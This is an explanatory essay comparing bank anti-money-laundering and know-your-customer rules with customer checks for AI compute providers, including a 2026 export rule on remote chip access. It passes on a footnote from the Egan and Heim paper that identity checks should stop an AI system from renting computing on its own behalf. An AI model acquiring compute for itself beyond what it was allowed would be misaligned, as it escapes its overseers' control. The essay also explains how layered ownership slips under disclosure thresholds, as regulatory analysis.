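# What bank anti-money-laundering rules teach about the oversight of computing providers

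## Bank anti-money-laundering rules and customer checks for computing providers

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other firms to help detect and prevent the disguising of criminal money and the financing of terrorism. A bank must identify its customers and the people who own any customer that is a company, monitor their accounts, and report certain transactions to the government. Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed similar duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out chips in their data centers, usually as a cloud service. Most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on these companies because few can afford their own data centers. A US export rule of November 2026 imposes some of the proposed duties. The bank rules are more than fifty years old, and their long record of costs, evasions and results can be used to judge similar duties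 for compute providers.

### One customer's path through a bank

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look like honest income. A drug wholesaler who is paid in banknotes cannot buy an apartment building with them without raising questions, so he deposits them in a car wash's account as if they were its takings (placement). He then moves the money through companies in several countries until the trail is hard to follow (layering), and brings it back as a loan or investment that he can spend openly (integration). Terrorist financing often puts honestly earned money to violent use, but it uses the same kinds of accounts and transfers, and governments have put it under the same rules.

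In the United States, banks' anti-money-laundering duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which has been amended many times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the act and receives the reports that banks file under it. The steps a bank must take are easiest to follow with a single customer, such as a small furniture importer that wants a checking account.

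The bank first identifies the company by recording its legal name, address and taxpayer number. It then verifies these details against outside evidence, such as a certificate of incorporation, a state's company register or a credit bureau's records. It also checks the names against the government's sanctions lists. If the bank is not satisfied that the company is what it claims to be, it should not open the account.

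A genuine company can still be a front, so the bank next asks about its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. American banks generally ask about anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the shares, plus one person who runs the business. These first steps, along with understanding what the customer does, make up the duty to "know your customer" (KYC).

Every later step depends on the bank's understanding of the customer. The importer says it will pay two factories in Vietnam about $50,000 a month and handle almost no cash. The bank records this as the expected pattern and gives the customer a risk rating. A high rating would bring enhanced due diligence, which means questions about where the owners' money came from, approval by a senior manager, and more frequent reviews.

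For eight months the account's activity is as expected. In the ninth, someone deposits $9,000 in cash on each of several days, at different branches, and the company then wires the total to a firm in a third country that has nothing to do with furniture. No day's cash exceeds $10,000, the amount above which the bank would have filed a currency transaction report (CTR) even without any suspicion. But the bank's monitoring software raises an alert because the deposits do not fit the profile and are just under the limit. An analyst reviews the history, perhaps asks the account manager for invoices, and decides whether there is an innocent explanation.

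If the bank finds no reasonable explanation for a suspicious transaction, it sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR), normally within 30 days. The report describes who did what and why it looks like crime. It is confidential, and the bank may not tell the customer that it exists. Filing does not freeze the money or require the bank to close the account, although many banks close accounts after repeated reports.

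FinCEN puts the report into a database that federal and state investigators can search. A detective interested in the importer may find it there, or an analyst may connect it with other banks' reports about the same foreign firm. The report serves as a lead, and investigators who want to build a case get the underlying records from the bank. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyzes banks' reports and passes them to investigators. Most countries have one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that 166 such units exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group.

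Congress built this sequence in stages. The 1970 act mainly required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1989 the Group of Seven governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes the international AML standards and evaluates countries against them. Its forty recommendations become binding only when a country turns them into law. Suspicious activity reports took their present American form in the 1990s, after a 1992 law allowed the Treasury to require them. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, required banks to run formal customer identification programs and redirected much of the system toward fighting terrorism. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 told the Treasury to set national priorities for the system and provided for a federal register of company owners. Banks therefore reported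 cash transactions for three decades before Congress required them to run formal identification programs, whereas the proposals for computing start with identity checks.

### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider knows much more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer does with it. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so a provider can calculate a useful upper limit on the number of operations a customer has run without looking at anything private. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision typical of AI training. A customer who rents a thousand of them for thirty days can carry out no more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The actual number will be lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the provider cannot tell from the bill alone how much lower.

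Orders for large jobs also specify the type of cluster and how the chips connect. Egan and Heim suggest that these details, along with chip-hours, can help distinguish training (building a model) from inference (using a finished one). The provider can see the internet addresses a customer connects from and whether large amounts of data are moving to or from a particular country.

A provider can ask what the computing is for, but it has trouble checking the answer, because training and large-scale inference both use a great many chips. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Egan and Heim would have providers rely on identity, quantity and cluster design, without inspecting code or data. This is partly because they expect an industry backlash against anything more intrusive, and they cite the FBI's 2016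 dispute with Apple as a warning. A bank can check a customer's purpose more easily. The furniture importer's bank, for example, could see the payee's name, which exposed the deception.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest early case for requiring computing providers to check their customers as banks do. Others, notably Microsoft, had already suggested the idea. The immediate problem was a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips over the internet, and no law required American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

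A bill then before Congress would have banned such rentals outright. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because it would push Chinese customers toward other suppliers and cost American firms market share. They also thought rentals were easier to control than exported chips. An exported chip cannot be recalled, and its owner can combine it with others unseen, whereas a provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any moment. That argument holds only if the provider knows who the customer is, which is why the customer checks that banks perform are relevant.

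The customer checks had a second purpose that was not limited to China. Training the most capable models takes so much computing that the largest customers are roughly the companies at the frontier. A government with a list of those customers would know whom to talk to about safety and could anticipate sudden jumps in scale. If the government later made safety standards compulsory, providers could check compliance before granting access. A footnote adds that identity checks should also stop an AI system from renting computing on its own behalf.

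Banking recommended itself as the model because it is where KYC is most mature. There is a practical convenience too: any company big enough to train a frontier model has already given its ownership papers to a bank, so it has them to hand. The duties that Egan and Heim list follow the bank sequence closely:

- The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, and for each beneficial owner a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number.
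- It would verify these against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
- It would watch for use that outgrows or contradicts the stated project, and keep records of whom it had served and whom it had refused.
- It would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile.

A bank has to decide for itself what is suspicious, but under this scheme's reporting duty the government would define suspicious profiles in advance. Possible markers include a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more computing than the current leading models needed. This should produce fewer and more uniform reports, but it would also miss any suspicious activity the government had not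 thought of.

All of this would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim define as a total number of operations. They suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the day. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so at first the scheme would apply to only a handful of customers, all able to handle the paperwork. This is their main answer to the complaint that bank KYC is ruinously expensive, but it will hold only for a time, because they estimate that training requirements double every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest projects grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would come to cover many developers some way behind the frontier. Egan and Heim therefore want government and industry to review the threshold regularly, with reason to raise it as training requirements grow or society becomes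 better able to cope with powerful models, and to lower it as training methods become more efficient.

Egan and Heim also draw lessons from banking that show the model's weaknesses. Rules without penalties do little. Regulators left the reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 set off a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by becoming more evasive. Egan and Heim expect developers to adopt a version of structuring, which in banking means splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. A developer could break one large training project into smaller ones, or spread it over several providers, none of which would see the whole. (They credit the 2001 act with making structuring a crime, but Congress had first done so in 1986.) Their remedy is for providers to share information,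 which American antitrust law may restrict, so they ask the government for guidance on what competitors may tell each other. They also note that shell companies had continued to thwart FinCEN, and that the bank rules depend on international bodies that had no equivalent in computing.

The paper proposes a bank-style scheme for computing providers and supports it by analogy with banking. It argues that the scheme is feasible and would give the government information it lacks. It does not show that KYC reduced financial crime, and makes little attempt to.

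### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

The Commerce Department took the first step toward something like this design in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reporting requirement.

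The US government then pursued customer checks mainly through export law. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published a rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China. It requires recipients to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS took a larger step on November 16, 2026, when it announced an interim final rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule took effect on publication three days later.

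The BIS rule targeted chip rentals abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not buy the best chips but could rent them in neighboring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had risen in the ranking of chip importers. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all.

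The rule's main requirement is that sellers get a license from BIS to ship advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. It measures the computing capacity provided, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the computation performed. A company falls under the restriction if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

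BIS adds up data centers that share their workloads over a network, so splitting capacity between buildings does not avoid the requirement. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the requirement also covers middlemen, meaning customers from an unrestricted country who train AI models for a restricted company or supply models to one. The one exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, and anyone who relies on it must file a report with BIS.

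The requirement also applies after the chips are sold. If a data center in Thailand, for example, buys chips to serve local customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its own license. WilmerHale points out that the duty to get this license falls on whoever has the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. Sellers who ship without a license must warn the buyer about this, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

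In export law, a seller "knows" of a forbidden use even if it is only aware of a high probability of one. To show that it had no such knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, that is a red flag, and unless the seller resolves it, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. In practice, a data center's failure to answer blocks the sale, much as a bank turns away a customer it cannot identify. Unlike the bank, however, the seller must ask about its customer's customers, with whom it has no dealings.

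Law firms describe the ownership test differently, apparently because the rule contains two. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The customer checks must also cover whether any customer is "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an embargoed country, according to the rule as quoted in the National Law Review. Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), combines the two tests and describes the license requirement itself as reaching companies that persons in those countries own or control. On the headquarters wording alone, a Singaporean firm with no parent company and a Chinese investor holding a fifth of its shares would not trigger a license, but the data center would still have to find out about the investor, and the seller would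 have to ask. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership, which would narrow the gap between the two tests.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a heightened risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports each shipment to BIS monthly, naming the parties and their parent companies. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, but Greenberg Traurig, in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attributes the Emirates' separate treatment to an earlier rule. BIS can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against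 governments that tolerate evasion.

The 2026 rule is an export-license rule, not a reporting regime like the one for banks. A bank serves its customer, monitors the activity, and reports afterwards if something looks wrong. Under the 2026 rule, the government decides beforehand whether a transaction may go ahead, and sellers keep what they learn about a data center's customers in their files unless BIS asks to see it. The rule has no equivalent of the suspicious activity report. It does require monthly shipment reports and filings for recommendation systems, but these cover set categories of transaction and don't depend on anyone's suspicion. The phrase "know your customer" also has its own history in export control, where BIS has long published guidance under that name.

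The rule also appears not to cover computing rented from data centers in the United States. The lawyers in the National Law Review reach this conclusion because chips installed there have not been exported. The rule therefore leaves most of Egan and Heim's second purpose unmet, since an American company could train the largest model in the world in Texas without this rule requiring anyone to check its identity.

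### The dispute over legal authority

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing looks more like a service, and BIS used to agree. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." BIS later backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 act to cloud access, but Congress had not passed it when the rule came out. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed a new law, and regards BIS's authority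 for parts of the rule as unclear.

The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because agencies sometimes support bills that only confirm powers they already claim. BIS also drafted the rule with some care, attaching the license to the chips, which are plainly goods. The export regulations already define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use, and the Thai data center that switches to Chinese customers fits that definition fairly well. An operator that has served Chinese customers for years and continues to do so is a harder case, because its chips have not moved and their use has not changed. BIS still says it must obtain a license within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a license would lift.

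BIS's new interpretation of an older control may be even harder to defend. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company was the purchaser or the remote user of more than half of a data center's computing, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves. A company that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have an obvious complaint that it had no fair warning.

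Commentary from early December 2026, such as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), describes the rule as BIS first issued it. An interim final rule is binding immediately, but BIS can still revise it and is taking comments until the third week of January 2027. The 90-day period for existing data centers ends on February 17.

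## Finding out who really owns a customer

The furniture importer's bank had to ask who owned at least 25 percent of the company and who ran it. These are separate tests of beneficial ownership. The ownership test counts shares held through other companies as well as directly, and often no one meets it. The control test requires the bank to name only one person with significant responsibility for running the company, such as its chief executive, so there should always be someone to name.

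### How an owner can fall below 25 percent

To measure an indirect stake, a bank multiplies the shares along the chain of companies. Suppose that the bank's customer is a company called Cedar. A woman named Lin owns 60 percent of Alder, Alder owns 60 percent of Birch, and Birch owns 60 percent of Cedar. Many small investors hold the rest of each company. Lin's stake in Cedar is:

0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216, or 21.6 percent

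Lin's stake in Cedar is below 25 percent, so the ownership test does not require Cedar to name her. Nobody else reaches 25 percent either. Yet Lin controls Cedar through her majority in Alder. She can choose Alder's directors, who vote its majority stake in Birch, and Birch's directors vote its majority stake in Cedar. For the control test, Cedar can name its chief executive, who owes the job to directors Lin put in place. Cedar can therefore complete the form accurately without naming Lin.

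An owner who controls a customer through majority stakes needs at least two holding companies to keep her indirect stake below 25 percent. With only one, she must own more than half of the holding company, which must own more than half of the customer, so her indirect stake is always above 25 percent. With two, she can keep control with a stake of just over 12.5 percent, and with three, just over 6.25 percent.

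A bank may ask about smaller stakes if a customer seems risky, but the rule does not require it to. Lawmakers can also close the gap by following control up the chain instead of multiplying ownership percentages. British law treats someone with a majority stake in each company in the chain as holding the last company's entire stake, so it would count Lin as holding Birch's full 60 percent.

### Asking the customer or keeping a register

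Governments obtain owners' names either by making banks ask their customers or by making companies report to a state register. The United States chose the first method in FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), which took effect in 2018. Under this rule, banks keep the owners' details, update them according to risk, and use them in monitoring the account.

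The customer names its owners, and the bank verifies that each person exists and is who the customer says, for example from a passport. The bank does not have to verify that the person owns the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that FinCEN lets a bank rely on the customer's word about ownership unless the bank knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it. A company that names its real owner's cousin as the owner will therefore usually pass if the cousin has a valid passport.

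The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 added a register by requiring most small American companies to report their owners to FinCEN, with an image of each owner's identity document. Investigators could search the register, and the act let banks consult it with the customer's consent, but the public had no access. The act's control test was wider than the one for banks. It covered everyone with substantial control, including control through intermediate companies, so Lin would have had to be reported. But FinCEN did not check whether the people in a report really owned the company, and relied instead on the threat of penalties for lying.

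Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016, and a 2018 directive required European Union (EU) countries to do the same. For years the British registrar, Companies House, published whatever companies sent it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, mention an owner listed as "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". Companies House began requiring directors and registered owners to verify their identities in November 2025, with a year's transition for existing companies. That should remove the absurd entries, but it has the same weakness as the bank check, because a real person with a verified passport can still claim shares that belong to someone else. British and EU banks must tell the registrar when a customer's entry conflicts with what they know, which partly addresses this problem.

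### An experiment with invented customers

Someone who wants to hide from these checks can start by buying a shell company, which has no real business, from a firm that sets them up for a fee. International standards require authorities to be able to trace such a company to its real owner, and in practice this depends on whether the seller asked the buyer for identification. To test whether sellers did, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need.

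The researchers randomly assigned sellers different versions of the email, so any consistent difference in the answers would come from the wording. In the low-risk version, the consultant lived in a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the Financial Action Task Force's identification rule, added a reference to penalties, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

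Of the sellers who replied, 22 percent asked for no identity documents, and 48 percent did not ask for the certified photo identification that the standard calls for. The table covers the international sample, which included only 63 American firms, and gives results as shares of all emails sent. Refusals and requests for weaker documents make up the rest of each row.

| Version of the email | Emails | Wanted no documents | Wanted certified documents | Did not reply |
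|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

The corrupt-looking consultant could get an anonymous company as easily as the Swede. Sellers were less likely to ask him for certified documents, mostly because fewer of them replied. Among those who did reply, about 33 percent asked for certified documents, compared with 34 percent in the low-risk group. Anonymous companies were harder to get in the terrorism version, again partly because fewer sellers replied.

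Telling sellers about the rule made no significant difference, and neither did warning them of penalties from the Financial Action Task Force, which cannot fine them. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can act against American firms, cut offers of anonymous companies from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Most of this drop also came from firms not replying. Among those that did reply, the share asking for no documents hardly changed, from 41 percent without the mention to 38 percent with it. The threat seems to have discouraged firms from dealing with the customer more than it led them to check him.

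Offering extra money lowered requests for certified documents by nearly five percentage points, which the report's summary overstates as a precipitous fall. The share of sellers offering a company with no documents also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the extra money did not clearly make anonymous companies easier to buy.

Responses varied more between countries than between emails. To find a seller that wanted no documents, a buyer would have needed to approach about eight in rich countries, twelve in developing countries, and 25 in tax havens. In the American sample only ten firms asked for certified identification. No seller in the Cayman Islands, Jersey, the Bahamas or five other places offered an anonymous company.

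One explanation is that many countries, including the United States, did not license or regulate company sellers. An American firm that asked for no documents ignored an international standard but did not necessarily break American law. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well sellers obey a rule that binds them. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that did regulate their sellers had near-perfect records, which suggests that an enforced duty can work. The researchers also collected offers without buying anything, so some sellers may have asked for documents later.

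Many sellers never replied, and they may have been quietly screening out suspicious customers. To check, the researchers wrote to these sellers again, this time asking only whether they were in business and taking customers. More than 90 percent ignored that message too, so suspicion of the customer did not explain most of the silence.

### The experiment repeated, and a test of banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their ownership rules. Findley and colleagues report that the share of emails that brought an offer with no documents required rose from 8.7 to 10 percent between the two rounds, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, which suggests some improvement. The list of sellers had also changed, partly because the researchers searched harder and partly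 because firms had opened or closed, so they treat their conclusions as tentative. The safest reading is that the new rules brought no visible improvement overall.

The same paper compares the first round with a database of each country's laws in 2010. Countries with stricter laws tended to have more compliant sellers, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. The United States was the most notable outlier among major countries, with sellers who were far less compliant than its laws would predict.

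*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) tested how banks, which are more tightly regulated than company sellers, check their customers. The researchers set up real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks hardly distinguished between them in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owners. The amount of money the customer offered to bring made just as little difference. The researchers suggest that banks may simply follow fixed routines. If so, a bank may well collect the documents on its checklist, but it will not reliably examine more closely the customers who most need scrutiny.

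### Europe closes its registers to the public

A public register lets journalists, competitors and foreign investigators look for false entries that an official would miss. The EU lost much of this benefit in November 2022, when its Court of Justice struck down the rule that anyone could see the owners of any company. Ruling on cases from Luxembourg, the court held that open access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and that EU lawmakers had not shown it was strictly necessary. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

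Authorities and banks kept their access. The court also accepted that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive wrote this into law and extended access to some others, including people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. It gave member states until July 2026 to put the access rules in place. The British register remains open to everyone.

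### The United States abandons most of its register

The government dismantled the American register almost as soon as it started. Most existing companies had until January 1, 2025, to report, but in the preceding weeks federal courts blocked the requirement, restored it and blocked it again. The requirement took effect again in February 2025. In March the Treasury said it would not penalize American companies for failing to report, and on March 26 it published an interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), that exempted them.

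FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Companies formed in the United States no longer have to report their owners, whatever the owners' nationality. Companies formed abroad must still report if they register to do business in a US state, but they can leave out any owners who are US persons. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the change. *BOI reporting*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, cites the states' figures that the number of companies that must report has fallen from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000.

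Supporters of the change point to the burden on small firms. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* attributes to FinCEN an estimate that compliance would take 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion in the first two years. Spread over the 32.6 million businesses that the coalition counts, that is a little over $900 and less than five hours each. That would not ruin a company, but nearly all of those paying would be innocent. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general also objected on principle, telling the Supreme Court in June 2026 that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states.

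Critics answer that the exemption protects the people the law was meant to find. A foreigner can stay off the register by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering one from abroad. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts that commenters raised this gap, and that the Treasury considered a narrower exemption that would still have required domestic shell companies with foreign owners to report. The department decided that the benefit would not justify the burden, partly because banks would go on asking their customers about ownership.

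The narrower exemption looks like the better choice. It would have spared the ordinary small businesses the Treasury wanted to help, and kept the reports most likely to matter. Bank checks are a weak substitute because they rely on the customer to say who owns it, and they miss companies that never open an American bank account. The register was unverified too, but investigators could at least compare a false entry with what the company had told its bank. The register operated too briefly for anyone to measure how useful that was.

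FinCEN also plans to delete the reports it already holds on newly exempt companies and people by February 2027. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* puts the number at roughly 15 million and reports that two county prosecutors have sued to stop the deletion. The prosecutors argue that the reports are valuable because investigators cannot know in advance which companies they will need to investigate. The states have also asked the court in their own case to halt the deletion. If FinCEN deletes the reports before the courts rule, a victory for the states could restore the reporting requirement without recovering what was deleted.

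In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to the bank checks on which the Treasury's argument relied. The 2016 rule made a bank identify a company's owners each time the company opened another account, sometimes twice in one day. FinCEN had suspended this in February 2026, and the proposal would make the relief permanent. A bank would check ownership at three points:

- when the company opens its first account
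- when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer
- when the bank's own risk procedures call for it

WilmerHale, in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), welcomes this part because asking the same customer for the same information has little value and annoys customers. That seems right, since repeating an unverified statement doesn't make it more reliable. But ownership could change without the bank noticing. Under the February order, even when a bank later reviews a customer, it can rely on the old information if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is still correct.

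Other parts of the proposal concern immigration. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, as a beneficial owner's identifying number. The proposal would also expressly allow banks to ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the proposal would also let banks get ownership information from third parties, as long as the customer certifies it. An outside source might catch something the customer left out. The proposal would not change the 25 percent line or the control test. FinCEN is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

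### What a data center could check

The 2026 remote-access rule applies one test to a customer's headquarters and another to its owners. Suppose Lin lives in Shenzhen, Alder and Birch have their headquarters in Singapore, and Cedar is a Delaware company renting chips in Malaysia. Cedar does not count as Chinese under the headquarters test alone, because its ultimate parent is Alder. The ownership test should still identify Lin, because it covers indirect control and, as law firms quote it, sets no minimum share. But the data center will learn about her only if Cedar tells it.

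The data center has few ways to test Cedar's answer. Delaware does not record beneficial owners when someone forms a company there, and Cedar no longer has to report them to FinCEN. Cloud companies could never search FinCEN's register, but American investigators have lost a filing they might have compared with a customer's answers. If Alder were a Dutch company instead, the data center would have to show a legitimate interest to see the record of its owners, and EU law ties that interest to money laundering, not export control. If Alder were British, anyone could look up the record, but it would contain what Alder had chosen to declare.

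Besides requiring a form, a data center can ask for a lawyer-certified share register from every company in the ownership chain and refuse customers that will not supply them. This costs much less per customer for a provider with a few dozen very large clients than for a bank with millions of small ones. The registers would still not reveal that someone holds shares in her own name on behalf of another person, which is hard to discover without an informant or a court order.

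In the shell-company experiments, sellers took little notice of a rule when no one with power over them enforced it, and banks with detailed rules still treated risky and harmless customers alike. A data center's written KYC policy is therefore poor evidence that its staff would notice a customer like Cedar. BIS could get better evidence by running a similar experiment, in which it sends data centers inquiries from invented customers with Chinese owners two companies up the chain and records which data centers ask who the owners are.

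## Customers of customers in correspondent banking and resold computing

Much of the money that passes through a large bank belongs to customers of other banks that use its services, so the large bank has no forms or passports from them. Computing has a similar arrangement when one company rents chips from a provider and lets another company use them.

### A payment through another bank's account

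Suppose a hotel in Fiji buys $80,000 of kitchen equipment from a manufacturer in Ohio. The hotel uses a small local bank, Coral, which has no American branch and no direct access to US payment systems. Coral therefore keeps dollars in a correspondent account at a large bank in New York. A correspondent account is one that a bank holds for another bank, which uses it to serve its own customers. The New York bank is called the correspondent, and Coral is called the respondent.

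Coral takes the money from the hotel's account and sends the New York bank a message with the hotel's name, address and account number, the manufacturer's name and bank, and the amount. The New York bank checks the names against sanctions lists, takes $80,000 from Coral's account and forwards it to the manufacturer's bank. The New York bank never sees the hotel's registration papers or learns who owns the hotel, and relies on Coral to have checked.

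Now suppose that Reef, a still smaller bank in Tonga, keeps its dollars at Coral. When a trading company that banks with Reef pays an American supplier, Reef asks Coral to send the dollars, and Coral uses its New York account. Reef is a nested bank. Nesting is legal, and a small bank may have no other way to make dollar payments, especially since many large banks have closed correspondent accounts. But it puts the New York bank one step further from the facts:

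| Fact | The hotel's payment | The trading company's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's name and account number | In Coral's message | In the message only if Reef and Coral both pass them on |
| Who checked the payer's identity | Coral, which the New York bank has examined | Reef, which it may never have heard of |
| Payer's owners and usual business | Coral can supply them | Coral has to ask Reef |
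| Rules and supervisor behind the check | Fiji's | Tonga's |

### What American law requires

Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires American banks to investigate the foreign banks they serve. The New York bank must consider Coral's business and markets, the purpose of the account, the history of the relationship, Fiji's anti-money-laundering rules, and Coral's own record. It must also compare the account's activity with what it expected. The American rules expressly require it to look for nested banks (other foreign banks that use the account) only if Coral belongs to certain high-risk groups, such as banks whose "offshore" license bars them from serving local residents. If it finds any, it must take reasonable steps to assess the risks they bring, which can include learning their names.

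Section 313 bans accounts for shell banks, which have a license but have no physical presence in any country and don't belong to a supervised banking group. The New York bank must also take reasonable steps to ensure that Coral does not let a shell bank use Coral's account there. This duty applies whatever Coral's risk rating. Coral usually signs a certificate and renews it every three years.

Section 319(b) gives investigators access to records that the New York bank does not have. The New York bank must record who owns Coral and who in the United States will accept legal papers for it. The Treasury or the Attorney General can then subpoena Coral's records, including those kept in Fiji. If Coral neither complies nor goes to court, they can make the New York bank close the account within ten business days. Subpoenas originally had to concern the correspondent account, but the Anti-Money Laundering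 Act of 2020 extended them to any account at the foreign bank. Reef has no American account, so investigators using this power can get only the records Coral has on Reef and its customers.

Banks gather much of what they need for these checks through a standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. It has more than a hundred questions on topics such as ownership, products, staff and controls. Some cover whether the respondent lets other banks use its accounts, and how it identifies and checks them. The shared form saves Coral from filling in a different one for every correspondent. But Coral supplies the answers itself, and the New York bank needs site visits, public records or unusual payments to discover a false one.

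### Why banks need not know every customer's customer

None of these provisions requires the New York bank to identify the hotel as it would its own customer. But by the mid-2010s many banks feared that regulators expected them to, and gave this as one reason for closing correspondent accounts. In its October 2016 guidance on correspondent banking, the Financial Action Task Force wrote that its standards do not require a correspondent to carry out customer checks on its respondent's customers.

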